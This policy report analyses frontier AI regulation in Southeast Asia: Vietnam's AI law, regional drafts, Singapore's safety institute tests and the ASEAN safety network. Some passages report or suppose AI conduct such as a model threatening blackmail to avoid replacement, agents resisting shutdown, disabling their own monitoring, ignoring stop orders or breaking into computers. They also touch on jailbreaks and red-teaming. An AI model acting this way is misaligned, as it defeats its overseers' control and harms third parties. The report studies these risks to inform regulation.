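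No public reason is on record for the other changes, which dropped the National AI Committee, eased the rules on foreign providers and removed the voluntary code. *The draft Artificial Intelligence Law is to be adjusted* (Nam Anh, 2025) reports that deputies wanted more clarity about the committee. If officials wrote their reasons down, the reasons are most likely in two documents in the Assembly's library: the legal appraisal of 18 October, *Báo cáo thẩm định dự án Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (Vietnam's Ministry of Justice, 2025), and the submission of 7 November, *Tờ trình dự án, dự thảo Luật Trí tuệ nhân tạo* (Vietnam's Government, 2025).

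The drafts show that Vietnam's drafters knew the finished EU chapter on models and had already adapted it. This rules out the explanation that Vietnam lacks rules on models because its drafters worked from the European Commission's 2021 proposal, which had none.

Acharya's theory of localisation does somewhat better. It predicts that a foreign rule will survive if it gives an existing ministry something useful to do. The October drafts assigned the designation of models to a committee that did not yet exist, so once the committee was removed, nobody would have been responsible for part of the chapter. But the second draft also put the science ministry in charge of the criteria for systemic risk, so that ministry could have kept the rest of the chapter if it had wanted to.

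The government may also have wanted to make the whole law easier on foreign suppliers, which include the developers of the most capable models. The same draft that cut the obligations on models relaxed several rules for foreign suppliers. This is a guess based on the changes appearing together, and there is no published evidence of who asked for the cut.

### What the law still requires of model developers

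The phrase "general-purpose AI models" remains in two articles of Vietnam's law. Article 16 provides for state investment in these models as part of national AI infrastructure, and Article 18 gives priority to research on them. Article 25 adds support for companies that develop foundation models. The law puts no special duties on companies that train general-purpose models.

The rest of Articles 16 to 27 covers data, strategy, start-ups, education, clusters, ethics and the state's own use of AI. Article 16(5) could affect foreign developers indirectly. It requires important AI applications in essential sectors to run on national AI infrastructure if the prime minister puts them on a list. This requirement applies regardless of the model's capabilities. A hospital with a listed application might be unable to use a model that runs only on servers in California.

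The law still includes model developers, but few of its duties apply to them. Article 3 defines a developer as anyone who designs, trains, tests or fine-tunes all or part of a model, algorithm or system and has direct control over the methods, data or parameters. An American company that trains a frontier model fits that definition.

**The ban on disabling human control.** Article 7(4) forbids anyone to obstruct, disable or falsify the mechanisms for human supervision, intervention and control that the law requires. Neither October draft included this prohibition, so lawmakers added it around the time they removed the rules on models.

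A bus company would break this rule if it disconnected the control that lets its staff stop a self-driving bus. The ban's reach is limited, however, because the law sets specific requirements for human control only for high-risk systems, though Article 4 states human control as a principle for all AI. The ban also applies only to people and organisations. If a model switched off its own monitoring mid-task, there might be no offender, unless someone had built or used it for that purpose.

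Article 12, on serious incidents, is the strongest surviving provision for frontier safety. When a serious incident occurs in an AI system, its developers and providers must urgently fix, suspend or recall the system, and must notify the authorities. Deployers and users must record the incident, report it and help with the repair. These duties apply to systems at every risk level.

The definition of a serious incident covers events that cause, or are likely to cause, significant damage to cybersecurity. If a Vietnamese freight company uses an AI agent to book lorries, and the agent breaks into a supplier's computers to get better prices, both the freight company and the firm that sold the agent must report it. The American company that trained the model must also report it if its activities count as taking place in Vietnam. Malaysia's cybersecurity law, by comparison, puts this duty only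 on the victim.

Article 12 applies only once something has gone wrong in a working system. If an American company discovers in its own tests that its model can break into computers, it doesn't have to tell Vietnam. The draft of 10 October went a little further, because technical faults and unexpected behaviour could trigger the duties even without serious harm.

The law doesn't set a deadline for reports either, leaving the details to the government. *Vietnam artificial intelligence law foundation and outlook* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) listed the thresholds for reporting incidents among the matters that still needed clarifying in February 2026.

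Foreign developers could also argue that the law does not apply to them. It covers foreign organisations "involved in AI-related activities in Vietnam", which is narrower than the October wording about effects on Vietnamese users. A company that sells access to its model in Hanoi is probably covered, but one that publishes its model online for anyone to download could say that it does nothing in Vietnam. The final law exempts only defence, security and encryption work, not research or internal testing. An agent that escaped from a test in Hanoi would therefore be covered, but one that escaped from a test in California and broke into a bank in Hanoi might not be.

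**Limits on disclosure.** Article 14 lets providers of high-risk systems keep their source code, parameters and trade secrets confidential, and Article 15 extends this protection to medium-risk systems. Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers a model learns in training. Companies have good reason to guard them, because anyone who obtains them can run the model without the developer's permission.

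The same protection could limit outside evaluation. Testers can learn a good deal by sending a model questions, but a refusal doesn't show whether the model is unable to help with an attack or is only blocked by its safeguards. Some tests therefore need more access, such as a version without safeguards, and studying a model's internal workings usually requires its parameters. Vietnam's law gives outside testers no right to either.

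Inspectors have somewhat more power than these two articles suggest. Article 28 requires companies to give them technical files, logs, training data and other information needed to find the cause of an incident or violation, within the limits of intellectual property law. Article 31 requires officials to keep this material confidential and mentions source code and algorithms, so lawmakers evidently expected officials to see some of both.

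Article 10 also allows supervision of medium-risk systems to include sample testing or assessment by independent organisations, and a public chatbot could well be a medium-risk system. The wording would let the ministry hire specialists to test a chatbot for whether it helps with cyberattacks, as well as for deception. But it is doubtful whether a provider would have to give them more than ordinary access, and nothing suggests that lawmakers had such tests in mind.

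### The checklist across the region

The checklist gives fairly consistent results across the other texts. "In part" means a duty or power applies to the company that trained the model, but only through a product built on that model or through a category much broader than the most capable models. Malaysia's proposal counts as drafted here, although the government has so far published only a consultation paper.

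| Provision | Vietnam's law | Thailand's draft | Malaysia's proposal | Singapore's frameworks | ASEAN guides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Category for the most capable models | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| 2. Notification | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| 3. Capability evaluation | Absent | Absent | Absent | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| 4. Risk assessment and mitigation | Absent | Drafted, in part | Drafted, in part | Voluntary | Voluntary |
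| 5. Serious-incident reporting | Binding, in part | Absent | Drafted, in part | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| 6. Model security | Absent | Absent | Absent | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| 7. Powers over developers | Binding, in part | Drafted, in part | Drafted, in part | Absent | Absent |

Only two of the 35 entries are binding, both in Vietnam and both partial. Guidance from Singapore and ASEAN covers more of the safety work, but developers can ignore it. The data protection record gave reason to expect that the region's laws would include risk tiers more often than duties to test, secure and report on frontier models, and so far they have.

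Some of these classifications are debatable. Article 12 of Vietnam's law makes developers responsible for the security of AI systems, but the same sentence binds ordinary users, so it can hardly be a model security rule that requires everyone to guard a model's parameters against theft. Thailand's draft would require developers of generative AI to assess risks, a duty that would cover image generators as well as frontier models. In Malaysia, anyone who trains or adapts a model would count as a developer and could share the duties for a high-risk system built on it.

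Thailand could add a lot to its rules without rewriting its draft. Under the draft's licensing category, a royal decree could require notification or a licence for chatbots built on models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. That would come close to the first two provisions on the checklist, although it would apply to the chatbot rather than the underlying model.

All five texts lack a category for the most capable models. The absence is slightly less damaging than it first appears, because some duties can apply to every developer, as Vietnam's incident duty does. That approach would work badly for evaluation. A law that made every developer test whether its models could help with biological weapons would burden thousands of small firms whose models never could, and lawmakers would rightly reject it.

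South Korea has shown that an Asian government can set a compute threshold in a binding law. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and imposes safety duties on developers of AI systems trained with at least 10^26 floating-point operations, ten times the EU's threshold. These developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout each system's life, and must have arrangements for monitoring and responding to safety incidents.

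Korea's law attaches these duties to systems, so it doesn't separate models from products as the EU does. It shows that a government can adopt a compute threshold without the rest of the EU's structure. Vietnam took South Korea as one of its examples, so its omission of a threshold is less likely to be due to ignorance. Korea also has a more direct reason to write the rule, because it has large technology companies of its own that might one day train such systems.

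### A Malaysian warning about systems that resist shutdown

On 28 October 2026, a Malaysian minister raised concerns about AI systems that resist being shut down, citing reports by the American developer Anthropic. This is a frontier safety concern in the strict sense because it is about how a model behaves rather than what customers use it for. In one test that Anthropic published in 2025, a model given fictional emails showing that an engineer was about to replace it often threatened to reveal the engineer's affair.

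None of Malaysia's proposed clauses closely matches the concern that a model might resist shutdown. The prohibited tier requires an intent to cause harm, and the developer of such a model rarely has that intent. The high-risk tier would require human oversight, which helps only if the system follows its overseer's instructions. A company could install a stop button and train its staff to use it, but still not know whether the model would try to bypass it.

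The proposed duty to report incidents comes closest, since it would cover unexpected effects that could have caused harm but didn't. If an agent at a Malaysian bank ignored an order to stop and an engineer then cut its network connection, the bank would have to report it. The authority could investigate and issue directions to reduce the risk. It is less clear whether a developer would have to report the same behaviour in a laboratory test abroad that put no Malaysian customer in danger.

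A clause that addressed the minister's concern would require developers to test, before release, whether their most capable models try to evade shutdown or monitoring, and to send the results to the Malaysian authority. It would need a category for highly capable models and requirements for notification and evaluation, all of which the proposal lacks. The Bill is not due in parliament until early 2027, so the government still has time to add them, but it probably won't. There is about a 10 percent chance that the Bill as introduced will include the category.

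The Malaysian government learned of the risk because Anthropic tested its models and published the results. If Anthropic had kept the results private, the minister would have had nothing to cite, and Malaysia would have had no power to demand them.

### Do importing countries need rules on models?

The omissions look sensible when judged by where the developers are based. The companies that train the most capable models are overwhelmingly American and Chinese, and many already have to comply with EU rules. A model's dangerous abilities are largely the same in Brussels and Hanoi, so a second government that repeated the evaluation would use scarce experts to produce a result that mostly exists already. Those experts could instead check hospital software or exam marking, where local data and local mistakes matter more.

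Vietnam also has limited leverage. If it demanded its own full evaluation, a developer could decide that the market wasn't worth the trouble. Vietnamese firms would then lose access to the best tools, and some would turn to models from less careful developers. A smaller country such as Cambodia would have even less bargaining power.

Vietnam's second October draft would also have burdened local developers. Its basic duties applied to general-purpose models of any size, and it exempted only open-source models from the risk assessment. A start-up in Da Nang that sold a small Vietnamese language model without making it open-source would have had to assess the model's risks and publish the results. The government was about to fund such models, so it had a reason to spare their developers the paperwork.

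This last argument is a good reason to drop the basic duties, but not the duties on systemic risk. The government could have set the compute threshold so high that no Vietnamese company came near it. Under the drafts, a model could also fall into the systemic-risk category because of its impact or by designation, but lawmakers could have narrowed those criteria too. The duties would then still have covered the most dangerous models, at almost no cost to local firms.

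People who defend relying on the EU tend to overlook that EU rules help other countries only when a developer offers the same model in Europe. A company could keep a model out of the EU to avoid the rules and still sell it in Jakarta, or a developer with no European business could release one for anyone to download. Either way, the importing country gets the model without the tests. The EU has already delayed its rules on high-risk systems, and importing countries would have no say if it also weakened its rules on models.

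Model security is a separate problem because it depends on where the computers are. A company based in California can train or run a model in a Malaysian data centre. Someone would then need to check the locks, staff and network in Malaysia to guard against theft of the model's parameters. A country can therefore need a rule on model security even if none of its own companies trains large models, and the need grows as it hosts more data centres.

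The seven provisions are best treated separately. An importing country gains fairly little by repeating capability evaluations, beyond some targeted checks such as whether safeguards work in local languages. It gains much more from the information those evaluations produce. A short clause could require any provider that notifies the EU's AI Office of a model with systemic risk to send the national authority the same notice when it offers the model in that country, along with its serious incident reports. The provider would have written these documents anyway, so it would have little reason to leave the market over the requirement.

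Such a clause would still have drawbacks. A report on what a model can do may describe weaknesses that criminals or a security service could exploit, so the authority would need strict confidentiality rules. It would also need at least a few people who could understand the reports. The clause would not cover models that never reach the EU, unless the country also set its own threshold, as Vietnam's drafters had planned to do.

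## Safety institutes and technical cooperation as a second route

Governments can also learn what AI models do, and press developers to fix problems, without passing a law. An AI safety institute is a public body that tests AI models and develops methods for judging their risks. Singapore has had one since 2024. ASEAN's leaders have agreed to create a regional safety network, and Malaysia is planning an institute. If these bodies can examine the most capable models and get developers to act on the results, it matters less that the region's laws don't cover those models.

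### Singapore's institute and its joint tests

In May 2024 Singapore's government made the Digital Trust Centre, a research centre at Nanyang Technological University, its AI safety institute. The institute studies how to test models, design and deploy them safely, and tell where content came from. It also advises on policy and works with IMDA, the agency behind the AI Verify toolkit. Being at a university helps it recruit researchers, but it has no inspectors, and Singapore has no AI statute under which it could appoint them.

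Singapore joined an international network of AI safety institutes at its launch in November 2024. The network later dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Its members run joint tests, and Singapore has led much of this work.

| Exercise | Participants | What they tested | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (2024) | Singapore, UK, US | General knowledge, invented answers and language skills of one open-weight model | Lessons on making tests repeatable |
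| Second (2025) | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, EU, France, Kenya, South Korea, UK | Safeguards of two open-weight models in ten languages | Safeguards varied by language and type of harm |
| Third (2025) | The same nine | AI agents: data leaks and fraud (led by Singapore), cybersecurity (led by the UK) | Agents did much worse than chat models had |
| Bilateral (January 2026) | Singapore, South Korea | Whether agents leak data during routine office work | Leaks occurred even when nobody was attacking |

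The second exercise is the most relevant to Southeast Asia, because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may comply in another language. The results were announced on 11 February 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Singapore and Japan released joint testing report for large language model safety*. The *Multilingual Joint Testing Exercise* (2026) covers Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. The teams gave the two models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to drop its safeguards).

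Another language model graded the answers, and people who spoke the language also reviewed them. The automated grader was more reliable in some languages than in others. This is a problem for any small regulator that hopes to save on staff by automating the grading, because errors in grading Malay answers, for example, could let an unsafe model pass.

Malay is the only one of the ten languages spoken mainly in Southeast Asia. Indonesians benefit indirectly because Indonesian is close to Malay, but speakers of Vietnamese, Thai, Khmer, Burmese and Filipino learned nothing about how well the safeguards work in their languages.

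The third exercise tested agents instead of chatbots. An agent can fail a safety test through its actions as well as its words, for example by sending a customer's identity number to the wrong person. According to UK AISI, the British institute, the agents passed about 40 percent of the tests in English, marginally more than in other languages overall. The two models' best pass rates in any language were about 57 and 35 percent. In the earlier exercise, which tested ordinary conversations, the best pass rates reached about 99 percent.

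The two exercises used different models, data and topics, so the gap is only a rough sign that agents are harder to make safe. The participants cared more about how to run such tests than about the scores. Singapore AISI's *Evaluation Report on "Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains"* presents the work as a step towards a common approach to testing frontier models in many languages.

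In the test with South Korea, the two institutes used 12 realistic scenarios to check whether agents could finish routine work without leaking data. Werner (2026), in *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage*, reports that leaks were a persistent risk even in non-malicious settings. A company that buys an agent to handle its invoices would therefore need to guard against leaks in ordinary use as well as attacks by hackers.

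Singapore also ran a red-teaming challenge in 2026, in which participants from 14 countries in Asia and the Pacific tried to extract private data from AI applications in English and regional languages. They found inconsistent security and inadequate protection across languages, according to Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026).

Some of the testing reaches companies elsewhere in the region. The technology arm of Kasikornbank, a large Thai bank, put an internal chatbot through Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a scheme in which specialists test companies' AI applications. The chatbot only explained insurance and other benefits to staff, and the team expected a routine check. The testers used hostile prompts in several languages and scripts, and GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* (2026) presents the case as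 a warning about multilingual chatbots. The bank volunteered for the testing while Thailand's AI law was still a draft.

Most of these tests check whether a product protects confidential information and refuses harmful requests, not what a model could do if its safeguards failed. The UK-led cybersecurity part of the third exercise comes closest to a capability evaluation.

### The Singapore Consensus

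The institute's research agenda goes further than its tests. In April 2025 more than 100 people from 11 countries met in Singapore to agree on what AI safety researchers should work on. Americans and Chinese both took part, along with staff of several leading AI companies. The resulting *Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* sorts the problems into three groups:

- **Assessment** covers ways to measure a system's risks, including its dangerous abilities.
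- **Development** covers ways to build systems that do what people intend and resist misuse.
- **Control** covers ways to monitor systems after release and intervene when they go wrong, including systems that might try to evade control.

The last group includes resistance to shutdown, the problem a Malaysian minister raised in October 2026. Research has addressed this frontier risk, but the region's legislation has not.

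A second edition followed in 2026. Singapore AISI's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge 2026* (2026) describes the growth in misuse and incidents over the past year, as well as a companion report on managing the risks of autonomous agents.

Research priorities are easier to agree on than duties. A company can endorse research on shutdown resistance and still release a model without testing for it. The Consensus matters for regulation mainly because a law that requires "state-of-the-art" evaluation, as the EU's does, depends on researchers having worked out how to evaluate models well.

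### The ASEAN AI Safety Network

Malaysia proposed the ASEAN AI Safety Network (ASEAN AI SAFE) and made it one of its economic priorities as ASEAN chair in 2025. In Kuala Lumpur on 26 October that year, the region's leaders adopted a declaration on the network, reaffirming their interest in AI's potential "while mitigating its associated risks" (ASEAN, 2025).

The network is voluntary and non-binding. CADE's *ASEAN launches AI Safety Network to coordinate regional standards and risk management* lists its functions as sharing knowledge, coordinating research, promoting cooperation between disciplines, and helping governments develop safeguards. The network would support two existing ASEAN groups, one of senior digital officials and one on AI governance, and work with companies, universities and civil society. The declaration names four risks: misinformation, fraud, cross-border harms and uneven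 technical capacity. All four are real problems for the region, but the network could work on them without testing a frontier model.

The leaders left the operating rules and a "sustainable funding model" to their digital ministers. They asked Malaysia to coordinate the next steps and bring a formal proposal to the ministers' meeting. The US-ASEAN Business Council's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Expected to Launch in 2026* (2025) describes a planned secretariat in Malaysia under a governing council of senior officials from the member states.

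The network's opening date has slipped. In August 2025, ASEAN's secretary-general looked forward to its formal establishment by early 2026 (Kao, 2025, *Remarks for Opening Ceremony of ASEAN AI Malaysia Summit 2025*). Two days after the declaration, Malaysia's digital minister, Gobind Singh Deo, gave a similar date for the headquarters (Engku Shariful Azni Engku Ab Latif, 2025, *ASEAN AI Safety Network Regional HQ To Be Established In Kuala Lumpur*).

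In January 2026 the ministers endorsed the declaration that their leaders had already adopted. Bernama's *ASEAN AI Safety Network Secretariat To Be Based In Kuala Lumpur* (2026) also quotes Gobind on the choice of city. As late as 18 July, Kao (2026) said in *Remarks at the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance* that the network "will be formally established within this year". It is unclear whether that had happened by early December. Apart from the declaration and the choice of a city for its secretariat, the network has no known output, and no budget, staff numbers or test results appear to be public.

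A delay of under a year is normal for eleven governments that decide by consensus. Funding is the bigger worry, because testing needs engineers, computing power and speakers of many languages. A secretariat that has to ask for money project by project would probably organise workshops instead of testing.

Kao told the same audience in July that, despite differing national interests, there was a consensus that "AI must not surpass or replace humans". Taken literally, this goes much further than anything in the EU AI Act. No ASEAN instrument contains a rule to stop AI from surpassing or replacing humans, or a way to assess how close a model is to doing so.

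ASEAN can produce binding agreements when its members want them. Kao said that negotiators had finished the Digital Economy Framework Agreement, a legally binding, region-wide treaty, and that members would sign it in November. The treaty provides for cooperation on AI, mainly to support trade and growth. The members therefore chose to make the safety network voluntary, though that was perhaps the only kind of network they would all have accepted so soon.

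Outside partners may supply some of what the network lacks. Japan and ASEAN launched an AI Safety and Security Partnership at their summit in Manila on 17 November 2026. It will look for ways to address new AI vulnerabilities, according to EconoTimes' *Japan and ASEAN Adopt Economic Resilience Statement at Manila Summit* (2026). An ASEAN–Japan statement published by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications also promises help with capacity building and attention to local languages. Japan's safety institute has already tested models alongside Singapore's, so it has practical experience to share. As of early December, less than three weeks after its launch, the partnership had reported no work.

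### Malaysia's planned institute

Gobind told parliament on 24 November 2026 that Malaysia was also developing a national institute, the Malaysia AI Safety Institute, under a body called AI Malaysia. According to Xinhua, the institute will research, test and assess AI safety risks, and develop evaluation methods and safety standards for every sector that needs them. The institute is still a plan and has published no tests.

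Malaysia's institute would have an advantage that Singapore's lacks, because Malaysia is writing an AI law at the same time. If three hospitals reported the same dangerous error in products built on one model, the proposed AI authority could ask the institute to reproduce the error, find out whether the model or the products caused it, and check whether a proposed repair works. Without that help, the authority would have to rely on the supplier's account.

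Whether this happens depends on details the government hasn't published, such as whether the institute can demand access to a model and whether the authority must consider the institute's findings. By hosting both the safety network's secretariat and a national institute, Malaysia could also share staff between them, but there is a risk that both would draw on the same few specialists.

### The case for a Southeast Asian approach

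*AI Safety Governance, the Southeast Asian Way* (Chua, Tham and Okolo, 2025) makes the fullest argument for building safety through cooperation. The report is by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, and AI Safety Asia, a non-profit that works with governments in the region. It argues that the United States, China and Europe are setting the rules for AI safety, and that Southeast Asia should take part before those rules are fixed.

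Their evidence comes from six roundtables between September 2024 and March 2025, with more than 30 participants, and from a survey of policies in all eleven countries. They thank contributors including officials from Singapore, Brunei, Cambodia and Timor-Leste and a policy officer at the EU's AI Office. Roundtables are a good way to learn how officials see their own constraints. But people who accept an invitation to discuss AI safety probably care about it more than their colleagues do, so the discussions may overstate how much governments want to act.

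Chua and colleagues find that every government in the region recognises AI's importance, though their perspectives differ. Policymakers are pragmatic, and try to learn from countries that regulated first and to balance safety against business. The region's diversity both helps and hinders cooperation. The governments' shared weaknesses are poor data, weak cybersecurity and too few skilled people.

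The ten recommendations, which cover the period to 2030, follow from this. ASEAN should make national approaches compatible without requiring identical rules, stay pragmatic about the great powers, and cooperate on training, research and catastrophic risks. National governments should carry out their existing policies, collect better data, address frontier risks, simplify their institutions and work with foreign partners. The "Southeast Asian way" of the title relies on language models that work in local languages, open-source safety tools suited to local cultures, and coordination through ASEAN.

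The emphasis on languages is the most persuasive part, because the EU's rules don't address them. Local testers could cheaply find failures that nobody else is looking for.

The proposals are weaker on what happens after a tester finds a problem. Chua and colleagues define AI safety broadly, as the management of risks associated with AI. Under that definition, a government that improves its data and funds a local chatbot has made progress on AI safety, even if it cannot make a developer fix a dangerous model. Making rules compatible across countries doesn't solve this either, because compatible laws can all leave out frontier models.

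### Access, powers and influence

The British and American institutes have tested some models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release, under voluntary agreements with the companies. Singapore's institute has apparently announced no such agreement, and the ASEAN network and the Malaysian institute are too new to have one. Testing open-weight models, like those in the second exercise, requires no agreement because anyone can download them. Testers can therefore stay independent of the developer, but they find problems after release, when nobody can recall the model.

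Small countries could still offer developers something in return for early access. A company that plans to sell a model in Indonesia would benefit from knowing beforehand whether its safeguards work in Javanese, so it might well agree to a language test. It would have much less reason to give a second or third government early access to test whether the model can help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, because the British and American institutes already run those tests.

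None of these bodies can require anything. Singapore's institute can't make a company submit a model, hand over its own test results or delay a release. The ASEAN network can't require its member governments to take part. Bad publicity can partly substitute for legal power, particularly when testers name the model, but UK AISI's account of the agent tests refers only to "Model A" and "Model B". Anonymity makes companies and governments more willing to cooperate, but it also means a bank that wants the safer model can't tell which one it is.

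The results of the joint tests reach regulators, the most powerful of which are outside Southeast Asia. The European Commission and South Korea both take part in the tests and have binding rules on the most capable AI. If Singapore finds that a model's safeguards fail in Malay, officials in Brussels and Seoul will hear of it. They might treat it as a sign that the safeguards are fragile everywhere. But the EU's duties cover risks to Europe, so a failure confined to Malay might not count.

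The United States took part in the first joint test but not in the second or third. Most companies that build the most capable models are American, so the government with the closest relationship to them has been absent from the network's largest exercises.

Inside the region, the link to regulators is mostly informal. IMDA's framework for AI agents came out after the third joint exercise. The tests may have influenced its advice to limit the data an agent can reach, since that advice fits the results on data leaks and IMDA works closely with the institute, but it is also standard security advice.

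### Preparation for a law, or a replacement for one

Supporters of the second route argue that a duty to evaluate models means little if no official can judge an evaluation. Kashyap argues that assessing an AI system requires evidence from both the supplier and the institution that uses it, and that suppliers should hand over their test results. Someone then has to read those results and notice what is missing. Reading the statute alone would prepare an official for this far less well than spending a year translating prompts, checking an automated grader and arguing with eight other governments about what counts as a pass.

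Joint testing also suits countries with small budgets. Kenya took part in the multilingual exercise, which included Kiswahili, without having a frontier developer or a large computing industry. Vietnam or Thailand could join on similar terms. Vietnam has a particular reason to join because its law gives outside testers no right to see source code or parameters, so the ministry will need testers who can learn a lot from a model's answers alone.

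Critics can reply that the ASEAN network is dangerous because it is easy to agree to, and that institutes let governments look active without imposing duties on anyone. A minister who has opened an institute and signed a declaration can tell parliament that frontier safety is being dealt with. Companies would encourage this, since voluntary tests are a small burden and they can withdraw from them.

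So far there is little evidence that safety institutes take the place of AI laws. Singapore preferred voluntary rules for years before it had an institute, so the institute can't be the reason it has no AI law. South Korea opened its own institute in November 2024 and passed its AI law the following month. Malaysia is preparing an institute and a law together. Its proposed law leaves out frontier models, but so do Vietnam's law and Thailand's draft, and neither government had a safety institute when it wrote its text.

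Singapore has the most experience of voluntary testing in the region, but it evidently doesn't think such testing is enough, because it has begun to ask for binding international rules. Its foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, proposed a UN framework convention on AI safety at the General Assembly on 26 September 2026 (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*). A framework convention is a treaty that sets general commitments and leaves the details to later agreements, as the UN's climate convention did. Balakrishnan called for common rules, testing standards and possibly a new international institution, according to CNA's *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards* (2026).

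A treaty also makes sense for a small state, because developers could leave a market of six million people but could not easily leave every country that signed. But such treaties take years to negotiate, and this one would need to include the United States and China, where the main developers are.

The capacity argument is the stronger of the two, provided that the law eventually gives the testers some power to draw on. Malaysia could do this fairly simply if its Bill let the AI authority send a model to the safety institute after a serious incident and required the developer to give the testers enough access to find the cause. The clause would not need a compute threshold or a separate category for frontier models, because the incident would determine which model to test. The testing would come too late to prevent the first accident, but Malaysia would no longer depend on the developer's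 account of what went wrong.

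## Who can enforce the rules, and what delays them

Vietnam is the only country in Southeast Asia with a dedicated AI law in force, so it offers the best evidence of what happens to a rule after a parliament passes it. Few of the law's provisions apply to the companies that train the most capable models. Developers must report serious incidents in AI systems, and the authorities can demand documents and suspend or recall a system. The effect of these provisions depends on the decrees that fill in the details, the dates from which companies must comply, and the officials who check that they do.

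### Vietnam's staggered start

When the law took effect on 1 March 2026, the government had not yet issued the decree, the list or the website that companies needed to comply with it.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 1 March 2026 | The law takes effect |
| 1 May 2026 | Decree 142 takes effect, with details on classification and documentation |
| 15 August 2026 | The list of 46 high-risk systems takes effect |
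| 28 August 2026 | The Ministry of Science and Technology opens the portal for notices and incident reports |
| 1 March 2027 | Grace period ends for most systems in use before the law |
| 1 September 2027 | Grace period ends for such systems in healthcare, education and finance |

The portal came last, according to *Cổng thông tin một cửa về trí tuệ nhân tạo* (2026) in the government's newspaper, Báo Chính phủ. Article 12 of the law requires companies to report incidents through the portal. For six months, any company whose AI agent broke into another firm's computers had to report it but could not do so in the way the law required.

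Systems already in use on 1 March 2026 have 12 months to comply, or 18 in healthcare, education and finance, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Another firm, Morrison Foerster, counts seven of the 46 types of high-risk system under the longer period: three in education, two in healthcare and two in banking. Article 6 of the law calls for stricter risk management in healthcare and education because AI there can directly affect people's lives and rights. The longer period means patients and pupils will wait longest for this protection, though hospitals and schools may well need the extra time to change their software.

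The grace periods seem to delay other duties as well as the high-risk ones. Article 35, as translated in LuatVietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence 2025, No. 134/2025/QH15* (2025), covers "compliance obligations as prescribed in this Law", which on a plain reading includes incident reports. If a bank had been using an AI agent since February 2026, the AI law might not require anyone to report a break-in by that agent until September 2027. The authorities can suspend such a system sooner if they find a risk of serious damage, but they would have to learn of the risk some other way.

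The law gives new systems no grace period. A company that launched an exam-marking tool in February 2026 has until September 2027 to comply, while a competitor that launched one in September 2026 had to comply from the first day. This favours older products, including any that their makers tested less carefully.

### Fines without amounts

An earlier draft of the law tied fines to a company's revenue. Lawmakers removed these penalties before the vote, according to MLex's *Vietnam passes first AI law, removes revenue-based penalties* (2025). Article 29 provides for administrative penalties, criminal liability depending on how serious the violation is, and civil compensation. It leaves the details of administrative penalties to the government.

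Vietnam's government does not appear to have issued a decree on fines under the AI law. The closest equivalent is Decree 401, which covers the digital technology industry and takes effect on 22 December 2026 (Vietnam Briefing, *Vietnam Decree 401*, 2026). The maximum fine is 100 million dong for an individual and 200 million dong (about $7,700) for an organisation (Báo Chính phủ, *Vi phạm hành chính trong lĩnh vực công nghiệp công nghệ số*, 2026). The offences include failing to supply information to an industry database and deliberately obstructing lawful software development. The decree probably doesn't cover duties under the AI law, because Article 33 of that law removed the chapter on AI from the Law on Digital Technology Industry.

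Even if a later decree on AI used the same maximum, a fine of $7,700 would hardly affect a large developer. The EU's maximum for a model provider is at least €15 million. Vietnam does allow large fines for unlawful data transfers, which it ties to revenue. The government probably treats the two differently because it wants to control which data leaves the country, but wants AI companies to invest and grow.

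For now, the authorities' strongest sanction is to suspend a system, which they can do without a schedule of fines. One of the 2025 drafts gave providers an express right to appeal such an order or go to court, according to the law firm DFDL's *Vietnam*. The final law has no such clause, so a company would have to rely on general administrative law. Suspension could cost a company far more than a small fine, but it also hurts customers. An official deciding whether to suspend a hospital's diagnostic software would have to consider the patients who need a diagnosis that week, and would probably hesitate over anything short of an emergency.

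Article 28 requires the authorities to publish their inspection findings and penalties, so outsiders should eventually be able to follow enforcement. No case seems to have drawn national attention by early December 2026, though a minor decision by a provincial office could easily have gone unnoticed. Even if there have been no cases, that would be little evidence of how willing the ministry is to act, because the high-risk list is under four months old and most older systems are still in their grace periods.

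### What companies asked for

Two days before the law took effect, the Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, asked Vietnam for an 18-month moratorium. CCIA (2026) was most concerned about certification and enforcement. It argued that the implementing rules were unfinished, companies had too little time to assess them, and Vietnam still had to build up its capacity for conformity assessment. It warned that uncertainty could deter companies from entering the market, and cited moratoria of 18 months in the EU and 12 months in South Korea.

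The dates of the decree, the list and the portal show that most of this was accurate. If CCIA's European precedent was the delay to the high-risk rules, it was weaker than it sounded, because the EU adopted that delay only in June. Vietnam did not grant the moratorium, but slow administration gave companies part of what they wanted. Because the list and portal were late, nobody could fully apply the high-risk rules for about half a year, and the missing decree on fines has extended the relief.

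On 20 May, five American business groups wrote to Vietnam's prime minister. Their letter, BSA's *U.S. Business Community Concerns Regarding Decree Guiding the Implementation of the Law* (2026), asked for a transition period of 18 to 24 months from the law's effective date for systems not yet in operation. It also asked the government to "reinstate" an exemption from penalties for first offences. That word implies that officials removed the exemption from an earlier draft of the decree, so not all the changes have favoured the companies.

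The letter also matters for frontier safety. The groups wanted the government to state that general-purpose AI is high-risk or medium-risk only when someone uses it for a specific purpose that carries that level of risk. They objected to numerical thresholds, including for processing power, that several ministries had put in the draft high-risk list. They also proposed that high-risk duties apply only to systems designed and deployed for a listed purpose. A model that could help someone attack a power grid would then be exempt from these duties if its developer sold it as a general assistant.

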